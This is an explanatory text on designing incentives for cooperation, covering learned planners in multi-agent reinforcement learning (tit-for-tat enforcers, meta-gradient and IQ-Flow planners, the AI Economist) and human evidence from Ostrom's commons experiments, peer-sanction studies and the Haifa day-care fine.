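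Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, has this property in a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, both players get 3 per round if the opponent always cooperates and average about 1 if it always defects. If the opponent alternates between defecting and cooperating, it gets 4 and then 0 while the tit-for-tat player gets 0 and then 4, so both average 2. No strategy keeps the opponent's average well above the tit-for-tat player's for long, and the opponent does best by cooperating.

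The enforcer can learn its strategy during play instead of starting with tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues give it a loss function that measures how far its strategy is from enforcing the desired relationship, and it reduces this loss step by step. In one experiment, it played 100 randomly chosen, non-learning opponents in succession. By the end, every outcome that any opponent could have produced against it lay close to a line running from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

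The method also worked in a game with two levels of cooperation, where players earned 2 each if both chose the milder level but only 1.5 each if both chose the fuller level. An enforcer that aimed for equal rewards made the milder level the best choice for a selfish opponent. In another test, many empty rounds separated the few that had something at stake. The enforcer still learned to align the two players' incentives, but the selfish learner did not always reach the higher rewards.

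A pair of agents that meet repeatedly may therefore need no outside payments, which avoids both the designer's costs and the risk that agents will manipulate the designer. But the conditions are restrictive, since the games have two players in interchangeable roles and the enforcer needs enough future rounds to respond to its opponent. Also, if one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average a payoff of 2 per round instead of 3 until another mistake occurs. In a larger group, an agent that retaliates by cooperating less may also hurt agents that did nothing wrong.

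## Training a planner to find the incentives

The payment schemes described so far use formulas worked out in advance. In a game like Gathering, nobody can write down how each payment will change what the agents learn, so researchers have trained programs to find the payments instead. Such a program is a planner, an external designer that itself learns.

The problem has two levels. On the lower level, the agents learn to raise their own rewards, including any payments from the planner. On the upper level, the planner learns which payments lead the agents to behave in ways that are better for the group. This is difficult because a payment comes after the action that earned it, so it raises welfare only if the agent learns from it and acts differently later.

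One solution is to let the agents finish learning under one set of incentives, measure the result and try another set. Mguni, Sison and colleagues set road tolls this way in *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019). Their simulated agents each routed a flow of vehicles through 8 junctions and 13 roads, modelled on part of London, and tried to keep their own travel costs down. Once the agents' behaviour had settled, an optimisation method used the results so far to pick the next tolls. Within 150 rounds it had singled out three roads for tolls, and welfare rose substantially. But each round takes a complete training run, which is practical in a simulator but not with real drivers. Another limitation is that the planner aimed for an even flow over certain roads, which may not give the shortest journeys if the roads differ in capacity.

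### Looking one learning step ahead

Baumann and colleagues avoid most of this work by predicting only the agents' next learning step. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameter that controls player $i$'s behaviour, and $\theta_p$ the parameters that control the planner's payments. Let $V_i$ be player $i$'s expected reward from the game, and $V_i^p$ its expected payment from the planner. Welfare is $V = \sum_i V_i$, which excludes the payments.

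Each player takes a small step in the direction that most increases its own total:

$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_i \left(V_i + V_i^p\right)$$

where $\eta_i$ sets the size of the step and $\nabla_i$ measures how fast a quantity changes as $\theta_i$ changes.

The planner cannot climb towards higher welfare in the same way. Welfare depends on the players' current behaviour, which the payments have not yet changed, so $\nabla_p V = 0$ and the planner would leave every payment as it was. It therefore maximises welfare as it will be after the players' next step. If the steps are small, this is approximately

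$$V(\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N + \Delta\theta_N) \approx V(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_i V$$

On the right-hand side, only the steps $\Delta\theta_i$ depend on the planner, and they do so only through the payments. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_p$ gives the look-ahead rule:

$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta_p \sum_i \eta_i \left(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^p\right)^{\mathsf T} \nabla_i V$$

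The bracketed term measures how much a change in the payments alters the push on player $i$'s behaviour, and the last term measures how much a change in that behaviour would alter welfare. The planner therefore increases a payment if doing so pushes players in a direction that helps the group. Jakob Foerster and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of look-ahead for a player that shapes its opponent's learning to its own advantage.

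In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, welfare is $2 + 2(p_1 + p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the players' chances of cooperating. Suppose both equal $p$, each player learns gradually as in the earlier example, and the planner pays a bonus $b$ for each act of cooperation. Raising $b$ by 1 increases the push on each player's parameter by $p(1-p)$, and raising that parameter increases welfare at the rate $2p(1-p)$. The planner's signal to raise the bonus is therefore $4\eta\,[p(1-p)]^2$, where $\eta$ is the players' step size. This is $0.14\eta$ when players cooperate a quarter of the time, but only $0.0004\eta$, about 360 times weaker, when they cooperate 1% of the time. So the planner learns very slowly that a bonus would help unless it starts before cooperation has died out.

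Baumann and colleagues tested a planner that could pay or fine each player up to 3 per round and that incurred a small penalty for spending. They ran each game ten times, with the planner on for 4,000 episodes and then off for another 4,000. The share of the gap closed, shown in the table, is calculated with a joint reward of 6 as the best attainable.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
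|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after switch-off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Joint reward without the planner | 2.024 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| Joint reward with the planner | 5.975 | 5.995 | 5.964 |
| Joint reward after switch-off | 2.60 | 5.728 | 5.986 |
| Share of the gap closed with the planner | 99% | 99% | 99% |
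| Share of the gap closed after switch-off | 14% | 51% | over 99% |

The planner succeeded in all three games while it was running, but its effect lasted fully only in the Stag Hunt. Without payments, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in that game but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, where greed returns as soon as the payments stop. The cooperation that remained in Chicken after the planner was switched off may not be stable. Its rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and could have fallen further with longer training.

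Even the 14% in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not very encouraging. A joint reward of 2.60 means the two players' chances of cooperating added up to 0.3 on average, yet they cooperated together in fewer than 1 game in 200. Nearly all the gain came from one player cooperating while the other exploited it, which raises the sum of the rewards but lowers the minimum. The standard deviation between runs, 0.69, was also larger than the gain of 0.58.

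During training, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later mainly fined defection, as the comparison of costs would suggest. Payments shrank as defection became rare. A Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs a permanent planner, but the planner does not have to keep paying out large sums.

The experiments also included a planner that could only move reward from one player to the other, and one that had to estimate the players' expected rewards from play. The table shows mutual cooperation at the end of training, with the average size of the payments per round in brackets.

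| Planner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, free to pay or fine | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Exact values, redistribution only | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Estimated values, free to pay or fine | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

The 69.2% in the Stag Hunt has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, as would result if about seven of the ten runs reached almost full cooperation and three reached almost none. Redistribution could have worked in this game, because a transfer of more than 1 from a lone defector to a lone cooperator would remove the fear of cooperating alone. Baumann and colleagues instead suggest that the best way to help is to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, which redistribution cannot do. The planner may have failed to find the transfer in time.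 In the Stag Hunt, one player's cooperation raises welfare only if the other cooperates too, so the planner's signal fades especially fast as cooperation declines.

Estimation hurt the results much more. Payments were four to eleven times as large, and cooperation was far lower in two of the games. In the Stag Hunt, payments averaged 4.89 per round, more than the 4 that mutual cooperation adds to the joint reward. Even this planner had access to the players' internal parameters. Baumann and colleagues describe how a planner could infer those parameters from the players' actions, but they left testing this to later work. With the original method, they got ten players to cooperate in a larger Prisoner's Dilemma.

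### Games with many steps

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the look-ahead to neural-network agents that act over many steps. The agents play an episode under the current incentives and update their policies. They then play again, and the planner measures the resulting welfare. The planner traces this result back through each agent's update to calculate the meta-gradient, which shows what change to the incentives would have increased that welfare.

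The simplest test is a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best total is $3 \times 10 - 2 = 28$. The planner must pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1, which leaves about 26. The meta-gradient planner reached this figure, and it also reached the best possible figure of 40 with ten agents and five needed at the lever. In a smaller version, it learned to pay the agent at the lever slightly more than 1 and to stop paying the one that left.

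An ordinary reinforcement learner almost always failed as the planner. It chooses incentives to improve the current episode, but the agents have not yet adapted their behaviour to those incentives. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the ordinary learner left both agents competing for apples. The meta-gradient planner gave one agent incentives to clean while the other picked apples, and welfare came close to what a single program controlling both agents achieved.

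### The AI Economist and its critics

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses an ordinary reinforcement learner as its planner. The simulated agents gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. Work reduces their reward, and some agents are more skilled than others. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the agents' total income, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

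Yang and colleagues criticise this design because it adds another learner to a world that is already changing and gives the planner no information about how the agents will respond. Zheng and colleagues had to train the agents without taxes first and then raise the maximum rate gradually. When Yang and colleagues rebuilt the method and trained it this way, it failed to beat fixed tax rates based on the US federal system, which it had beaten in the original study. This is weak evidence against the original result, since they used a smaller map and rebuilt the method from the information available, but it suggests that the planner's success depends on details of training that are hard to get right.

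Without this staged training, the meta-gradient planner did better than the US rates. Equality was lower, but agents built and traded more, and even the less skilled had higher incomes. With staged training, welfare collapsed in one of four runs.

Another of those runs shows how a planner can exploit its own objective. After 1,300 episodes it had set high taxes on skilled agents, and incomes after redistribution were nearly equal. Measured welfare reached an early peak because production had not yet responded. Production then fell, reaching its lowest point at around episode 8,900, and recovered after the planner changed the rates. Suppose the score is income multiplied by equality, and income is 100 and equality 0.6, for a score of 60. A tax that lifts equality to 0.9 raises the score to 90 on the first day, but if income then drops to 50, the score falls to 45, so a designer who stopped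 the test on the first day would adopt a harmful tax.

### Planners that do not read the agents' parameters

The planner needs each agent's parameters and learning updates to calculate a meta-gradient. Yang and colleagues suggest using models trained to imitate the agents instead. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) does without these models. Its planner stores records of the agents' observations, actions and rewards. It uses these records to estimate which action by each agent would be best for the group and which would be best for the agent itself after incentives, given what the others are doing. If the two actions differ, the planner adjusts the incentives until they match.

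In a payoff table, IQ-Flow thereby removes both greed and fear. It did this in repeated versions of all three classic games, with incentives of at most 2. In Escape Room, it led five agents to the best behaviour faster than the meta-gradient planner did. It also succeeded with ten agents, while Guresti and colleagues' own version of the meta-gradient method did little better than no incentives. They could not reproduce that method's earlier success, so neither group's comparison for the larger game is strong evidence.

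In two-agent Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched the return of agents that shared all their rewards. The meta-gradient planner came close but also paid the apple picker, which needed no payment. IQ-Flow's results became erratic late in training, when the agents' behaviour drifted away from what the planner had learned, so the researchers reset the agents every 1,000 episodes. A marketplace operator cannot reset what its customers' programs have learned, so the erratic runs may better indicate the results it would get.

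### Longer look-ahead and tests on people

A planner that looks only one step ahead can miss effects that build up slowly. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) instead scores its planner on a whole stretch of learning. Participants start with random behaviour and learn for a fixed number of steps while the planner's strategy stays the same. The planner then adjusts its strategy to improve its total score over all those steps, and the process repeats with new participants.

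Balaguer and colleagues trained a planner with and without access to the participants' learning. Without access, the method makes many slightly altered copies of the planner, lets participants learn against each, and adjusts the planner towards the copies that scored best. In two-player games, it made 10,000 adjustments, each using 256 copies and 50 learning steps per copy. The total was 128 million learning steps, which only a simulator can supply.

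In the first test, the planner played twelve two-player games to maximise its own return. It did as well as the best standard strategy in eleven and clearly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method thus works just as well for a planner that serves itself.

In another game, the planner's objective was the participants' average welfare. Four participants each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the planner divides it among them. If the planner divides the pool equally, participants get back 0.4 of each unit they contribute, so they do better by keeping their money. If the planner divides it in proportion to contributions, they get back 1.6 for each unit, so they do best by contributing everything.

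The trained planner beat both rules with simulated participants. Its advantage over proportional division must have come from getting participants to contribute sooner, which matters because the score covers all ten learning steps. Its final outcome could not have been better than under proportional division, because welfare is already as high as possible once everybody contributes everything.

Balaguer and colleagues then tested the planner on people, in 236 groups of four who played for real money. It again outperformed the simpler rules. However, many people dropped out, and the researchers replaced their choices with random ones, which they later removed from the analysis. These random choices made up 39% of all responses, equivalent to about one and a half players per group. The remaining people were therefore often responding to random behaviour, so this is only modest evidence that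 the planner would work in groups where all four people stayed.

The game follows one that Raphael Koster and colleagues used in *Human-centred mechanism design with democratic AI* (2022). In 2025, Koster and colleagues studied a planner for a resource that a small group shares over time. They trained and evaluated the planner with data on human behaviour and with programs that imitate people. This makes the simulated participants more like real ones, but the planner can then learn only about reactions that the programs reproduce.

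### Hidden traits, computed equilibria and networks

People and programs also differ in traits that a planner cannot observe directly, such as skills and preferences. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, train a planner to infer these traits. One part of the system searches a complete episode for traits that help predict what the agents did. Another learns to infer them before an episode ends. The planner uses these estimates to choose its incentives and to practise on simulated episodes, so it needs fewer real ones.

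The researchers compared it with standard learning methods in three tasks:

- *Facilities.* The planner places five facilities on a grid for eight agents that follow fixed rules, and aims to maximise visits. It needed the fewest training steps to match an ordinary reinforcement learner's final result, and it ended with the highest reward.
- *Teams.* The planner regroups four agents every ten steps without knowing which resources each can produce and store. Larger teams cost more to maintain. It again learned fastest and earned the group the highest reward.
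- *Taxes.* The planner sets taxes in the AI Economist's simulation for four agents that learn as it does. Productivity was about the same as under an ordinary reinforcement learner, and equality was much higher.

Only the tax task has agents that learn, so the other two are better evidence that the planner can infer traits than that it can steer learners. All three tasks compare the planner with other trained planners, which shows which planner is better but not how much any of them improves on having no planner. The share of the gap closed therefore can't be calculated from these results. An agent that understood the system might also change its behavior to hide its real traits, as agents can when a designer tests payments on them.

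In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) predict where the agents' learning will end instead of simulating it. They point out that the AI Economist simulates behaviour without any guarantee that it is an equilibrium. Their system uses a pretrained neural network to estimate an equilibrium of a game from its payoff table. Because this network also shows how the equilibrium shifts when the payoffs change, a planner can learn from it directly.

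The network predicts correlated equilibria, in which each player does best by following private advice, as with the coin toss in Chicken. It also predicts a looser kind, in which players must decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it. A game can have many such equilibria, and the network selects the one with the most random advice. One planner can then handle a family of two-player games, with 2 to 16 actions per player, without being retrained for each.

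In one task, the planner writes contracts for two agents whose actions the principal cannot see, and its objective is the principal's profit. In another, two agents choose machines for their jobs, and the planner taxes them to reduce the time until the last machine finishes. The researchers tested the planner on randomly generated games and compared the results with those under no intervention. They measured the effect twice, first with the network the planner had trained on and then with an exact solver. The figures in brackets are the shares of games in which the planner did not worsen its objective.

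| Task | Equilibrium | Effect by the planner's own network | Effect by the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: change in profit | Correlated | +0.25 (79%) | +0.05 (52%) |
| Contracts: change in profit | Looser kind | +0.33 (83%) | +0.20 (75%) |
| Taxes: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) |
| Taxes: change in finishing time | Looser kind | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) |

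With correlated equilibria, four-fifths of the apparent gain from contracts disappeared when recalculated with the exact solver, and in nearly half the games the principal would have done better without a contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the planner learned to exploit the network's errors. A local search starting from the planner's contracts raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29, which shows that there were much better contracts close to the ones the planner chose. Neither objective includes the agents' welfare, and a contract that raises the principal's profit could leave the agents with less.

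Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, study a planner that divides shared resources across a network. Each agent belongs to its own pool and its neighbours' pools. Cooperators put resources into these pools, the pools grow, and the planner shares out the proceeds. The agents follow a simple imitation rule and tend to copy neighbours that are doing better.

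An agent needs at least one unit for every pool it belongs to before it can cooperate, so one with three neighbours needs four units. Both obvious rules therefore fail. Equal shares reward defectors as much as cooperators, and cooperation falls almost to zero. Shares proportional to contributions sustain cooperation at about 50%, but an agent too poor to contribute receives nothing and stays poor. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one agent has everything, reaches about 0.65. With the trained planner, cooperation is close to 100% after 200 steps and the Gini coefficient is about 0.3.

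Oin and colleagues then turned what the planner had learned into a simple rule based on how many neighbours an agent has. The rule protects agents at the edge of the network from poverty, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number of neighbours, and redistributes resources away from the most connected. It performed almost as well as the planner and was more robust to changes in the network or the game's settings. A designer can publish such a rule, and the agents' owners can check whether the designer is following it. Using a planner to find such rules may be better than leaving it in charge.

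### Checking a claim that a planner works

The strength of such a claim depends on which agents the planner was tested with. A planner that trains alongside one group of learners may have adapted to their starting behaviour or speed of learning. A fairer test is to freeze the planner's rules and bring in agents it didn't train with. Guresti and colleagues did this in two-agent Cleanup. New learners under the frozen incentives learned faster and earned more reward than learners that shared all their rewards, although the researchers had treated the shared-reward result as an upper limit. The new agents used the same kind of learning as the old ones, so a test with a different kind is still needed.

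Chance can also make a planner look better than it is. Yang and colleagues ran the ordinary reinforcement learner eight times in Escape Room, and it succeeded only once, with the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events) they had used when tuning its settings. If they had reported only that run, the method would have looked reliable.

The next step is to switch the planner off and watch for long enough to see whether cooperation lasts. In the earlier example of a program that adjusts its behaviour gradually in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates 99% of the time when payments stop still cooperates about 98% of the time after 50 units of time. It falls to 50% after about 108 units, and to 25% only 5 units later. After a short test, a designer could wrongly conclude that cooperation no longer needs the planner. If cooperation does collapse, the planner may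 still be worth having, but the designer must budget for it permanently.

The reported result has to account for that budget. In Escape Room with five agents, IQ-Flow's reported total is 28 and the meta-gradient planner's is about 26, but the agents behave the same way in both cases. The second total is lower because it subtracts the payments. Even a penalty on payments during training can fail to count them. Baumann and colleagues penalise the average payment each player can expect, so a bonus and a fine can cancel out. If a player cooperates half the time, a bonus of 1 for cooperating and a fine of 1 for defecting average zero, so the penalty is zero.

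The planner may need information about the agents that the designer cannot get.

| Planner | What it needs from the agents | How the reported result treats payments |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Internal parameters and the way they learn | Leaves them out of welfare and reports them separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Internal parameters and learning updates, or models that imitate the agents | Subtracts them in Escape Room; returns taxes to the agents in the tax simulation |
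| Guresti and colleagues | Observations, actions and rewards | Leaves them out in Escape Room |
| Balaguer and colleagues | In one version, only the results of the planner's own choices | Needs no outside money in the pool game |
| Thoma and colleagues | Complete payoff tables, or costs and the chances of each outcome | Subtracts them from the principal's profit; leaves taxes out of the finishing time |

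A company that owns all the agents can supply any of this, but a marketplace operator cannot read its customers' programs. To use a planner that needs their parameters, the operator would have to build imitations of those programs, and the reported results would not apply to that setup without a new test.

Someone other than the planner's trainer should measure welfare, with a method that was not used in training. A planner searches for whatever raises its score, and an error in the score can be easier to find than a real improvement. The measurement should use the agents' original rewards and continue until their behaviour settles. It should also report how the worst-off agent fares.

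## What human institutions show about design

Researchers have tested trained planners mainly in simulations, but people have lived under designed rules for centuries. Their experience bears on the claim that only an outside power can secure cooperation, and on the claim that rules made for selfish people are safe for everyone because unselfish people would behave well anyway.

### Agreements without a sword

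Hobbes thought agreements worthless without a power to enforce them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by letting groups of people make agreements, fine one another, or do both. Their game represents a common-pool resource such as a fishery, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others.

In each round, eight people divide tokens between a safe investment, which pays 5 cents per token, and a shared one that stands for the fishery. If the group puts $X$ tokens into the shared investment, it pays

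$$F(X) = 23X - 0.25X^2$$

cents, which the players split in proportion to the tokens they put in. The group earns the most at $X = 36$, where one more token would add only the 5 cents it could earn safely. But a player who adds a token lowers the return on everybody's tokens and bears only part of that loss. In equilibrium each player puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64. With 10 tokens per round, each then earns 66 cents instead of 91.

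Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) collects the results of these experiments. Each score below is the amount the fishery added to the group's safe earnings, as a percentage of the most it could have added. The equilibrium would score about 40%, and a negative score means the group would have earned more by leaving the fishery alone.

| Treatment | Tokens per player | Score | Score after the cost of fines | Defection rate |
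|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – | – |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | – | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines only | 25 | 39% | no gain left | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85% | 69% | – |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 25 | 93% | – | 4% |
| Groups that had this choice but did not agree | 25 | 56% | – | 42% |

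Players who could not talk invested more and more tokens until returns collapsed, then cut back and began increasing their investments again. Those who could talk worked out the best total and promised to keep to it. Nobody enforced the promises, and the players learned only the group's total afterwards. Yet with 10 tokens each, they broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. When the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and most offenders went back to the agreed level. With 25 tokens each, the temptation to cheat was greater, and talking helped less.

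Fines barely helped when players could not talk to each other. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player, and most fines fell on heavy users. But some players who were fined retaliated blindly against light users, whom they suspected of fining them. A single discussion beforehand made the same fines far more productive.

The best results came from groups that set their own fines. But only six groups had this choice, and the four that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. The difference between 93% and 56% may therefore overstate the effect of the agreements.

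*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment in which participants moved figures around a screen to collect tokens, much as the agents in Gathering collect apples. Communication again did more than penalties. Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, suggest that communication may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently without an outside regulator. They add that later experiments recruited both students and people who live off shared resources.

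All of these groups relied on some outside power. The experimenters fixed the number of players, counted the tokens, announced the totals and collected every fine that a player paid to impose. The agreements and the willingness to punish came from the groups themselves.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Peer punishment would be of little use if people left every group that allowed it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006). Twelve people played 30 rounds, choosing at the start of each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Each person then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into their group's common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Everyone also received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on one another.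 Each token spent either added 1 to the recipient's earnings or took away 3.

A player earns 40 if nobody contributes, and 52 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes. Participants were reluctant to join the group with sanctions at first, but nearly all had joined by the last round. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). The table shows the last round of the original experiment and of three repetitions.

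| | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

In five of the seven laboratories, the original finding met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Warsaw and Oxford, members of the group with sanctions contributed much more but did not earn reliably more. The Oxford contributions should have raised average earnings from about 40, the level with no contributions, to about 48.6, but sanctions used up about 6 of that gain. A designer who measured only contributions would have missed this loss.

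The participants chose between two sets of rules that the experimenters had written, and from the second round on they could see what members of each group were earning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will accept a system of punishment when they earn more under it, but it doesn't show that they would invent one.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users of real commons often invent their own rules for sharing them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom describes the inshore fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who draw lots each September for named fishing spots. Each fisher moves one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. The system needs few guards because the fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there to notice an intruder.

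From many such cases, she derived eight principles that long-lasting institutions tend to share:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in.
3. Most people who are subject to the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences.
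6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, small local bodies operate within larger ones.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Much of the opposition was theoretical rather than empirical, as nine theoretical studies averaged only 2.33.

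They also coded 77 individual cases for each principle. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource well, or if the principle was absent and management failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones. Clear boundaries around the users had stronger support than clear boundaries around the resource. The eighth principle had the weakest statistical support.

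This is useful support, but it shows only association. An author who knows that a fishery has thrived may look harder for good monitoring there than in one that collapsed, and Cox and colleagues left a principle blank when a case had no clear information about it. A group that cooperates well for other reasons may also find it easier to hold meetings and appoint monitors.

Ostrom pairs these successes with failures of central control. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their land and water. The users' own rules lost their legal force, and governments lacked the money and staff to monitor the resources, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found better crop yields where farmers ran crude systems of mud, rock and sticks than where national agencies ran modern ones of concrete and iron. The agencies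 may have had harder sites, so the comparison doesn't prove that the farmers' management caused the better yields.

Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, concludes only that governments do not always manage shared resources better than the people who use them. The evidence supports this and refutes the claim that only an outside power can secure cooperation. But users who govern themselves still rely on a government to recognise their rules, and the members of most of these groups could meet, talk and watch one another.

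### Rules made for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorses the maxim that in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim but private interest. He finds it strange that a maxim should be true in politics but false in fact. His explanation is that people are more honest in private life than in politics, where those who serve their party's interests can count on its approval and learn to ignore what everyone else thinks.

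The economist Samuel Bowles objects that rules made for knaves can make people behave more like knaves. A designer who follows Hume assumes that incentives leave moral motives unchanged, so that a fine restrains the selfish and has no effect on anyone else. If the fine weakens those motives, it can do more harm than good.

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at four o'clock. In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini counted late-arriving parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six of the centres, chosen at random (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about the price of half an hour's babysitting, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The averages below are calculated from the counts for individual centres.

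| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is that parents had felt it was wrong to exploit a teacher's patience, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. That explanation fits Bowles's objection, but it doesn't easily explain why lateness stayed high once the price was zero again. Gneezy and Rustichini need to add a further social norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for that.

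Gneezy and Rustichini's other explanation needs no moral motives. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so a selfish parent might fear that the centre would expel the child. Suppose a late pickup is worth 30 shekels to the parent, who sees a 5% chance of an expulsion that would cost 2,000. The expected loss of 100 is enough to keep the parent punctual. When the manager introduces a fine of 10, the parent infers that the manager is unlikely to do anything worse, and starts coming late. Withdrawing the fine does not bring back the fear. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

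In online surveys that described a similar day-care centre, respondents said they would be late less often under a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was removed. People may behave differently from how they answer a questionnaire. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, provide field evidence that larger fines deter, since drivers ran far fewer red lights after the fine went up. These drivers already knew that the offence carried a fine, so raising it could not have reassured them in the way that the new fine may have reassured the Haifa parents.

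In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often crowd out other motives and less often strengthen them. An incentive can reveal what its designer thinks of people, suggest that the situation is a matter of business, make people feel controlled, or change the preferences they develop over time.

An incentive can reduce goodwill by a fixed amount just by being offered, or by an amount that grows with its size. Suppose people give 4 hours to a shared project without pay, and each unit of bonus would add an hour if their goodwill stayed the same. If offering any bonus reduces goodwill enough to remove 3 hours, a bonus of 1 cuts contributions to 2 hours but a bonus of 5 raises them to 6, so the designer should offer a large bonus or none. If instead the loss of goodwill removes 0.4 hours per unit of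 bonus, contributions rise from the start, but the designer has to pay more than a model of selfish people would predict. An experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini resembles the first case. Participants who received a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer in an intelligence test did worse than those who were offered nothing per answer.

Outside rules can also make people act more selfishly in a commons. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis ran a resource game with villagers in rural Colombia and reported the results in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000). An outside regulation that should have made selfish players better off failed to help, because the villagers became more selfish under it. Groups that could talk to each other instead of being regulated did better.

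But a small charge does not always backfire. In 2002, Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents per plastic bag after a publicity campaign that presented the levy as a way to protect the environment. Bag use fell by around 90%. The campaign gave shoppers a reason to see the levy as support for a shared aim, whereas the Haifa notice only announced a fine and how to pay it.

Hume's maxim is still a good test of whether rules can withstand selfish people, and a group that ignores such people can suffer badly. But rules that pass this test can still harm the motives of people who already cooperate, so a designer has to test the rules on them as well.

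### A school match, and Hayek's argument

Outside designers clearly improved New York's system for assigning pupils to high schools. Under the old system, more than 90,000 pupils a year could each apply to five programmes, and every school made its own offers. Some pupils received several offers and others received none. There were only a few rounds in which pupils could decline offers and schools could make new ones, so the process ended before all the declined places had been offered to other pupils. About 30,000 pupils a year ended up at a school they had not listed.

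Families and schools also had reasons to be dishonest. Some schools favoured pupils who ranked them first, so listing a popular school first could be a mistake. Some schools hid places to fill later with pupils they chose themselves.

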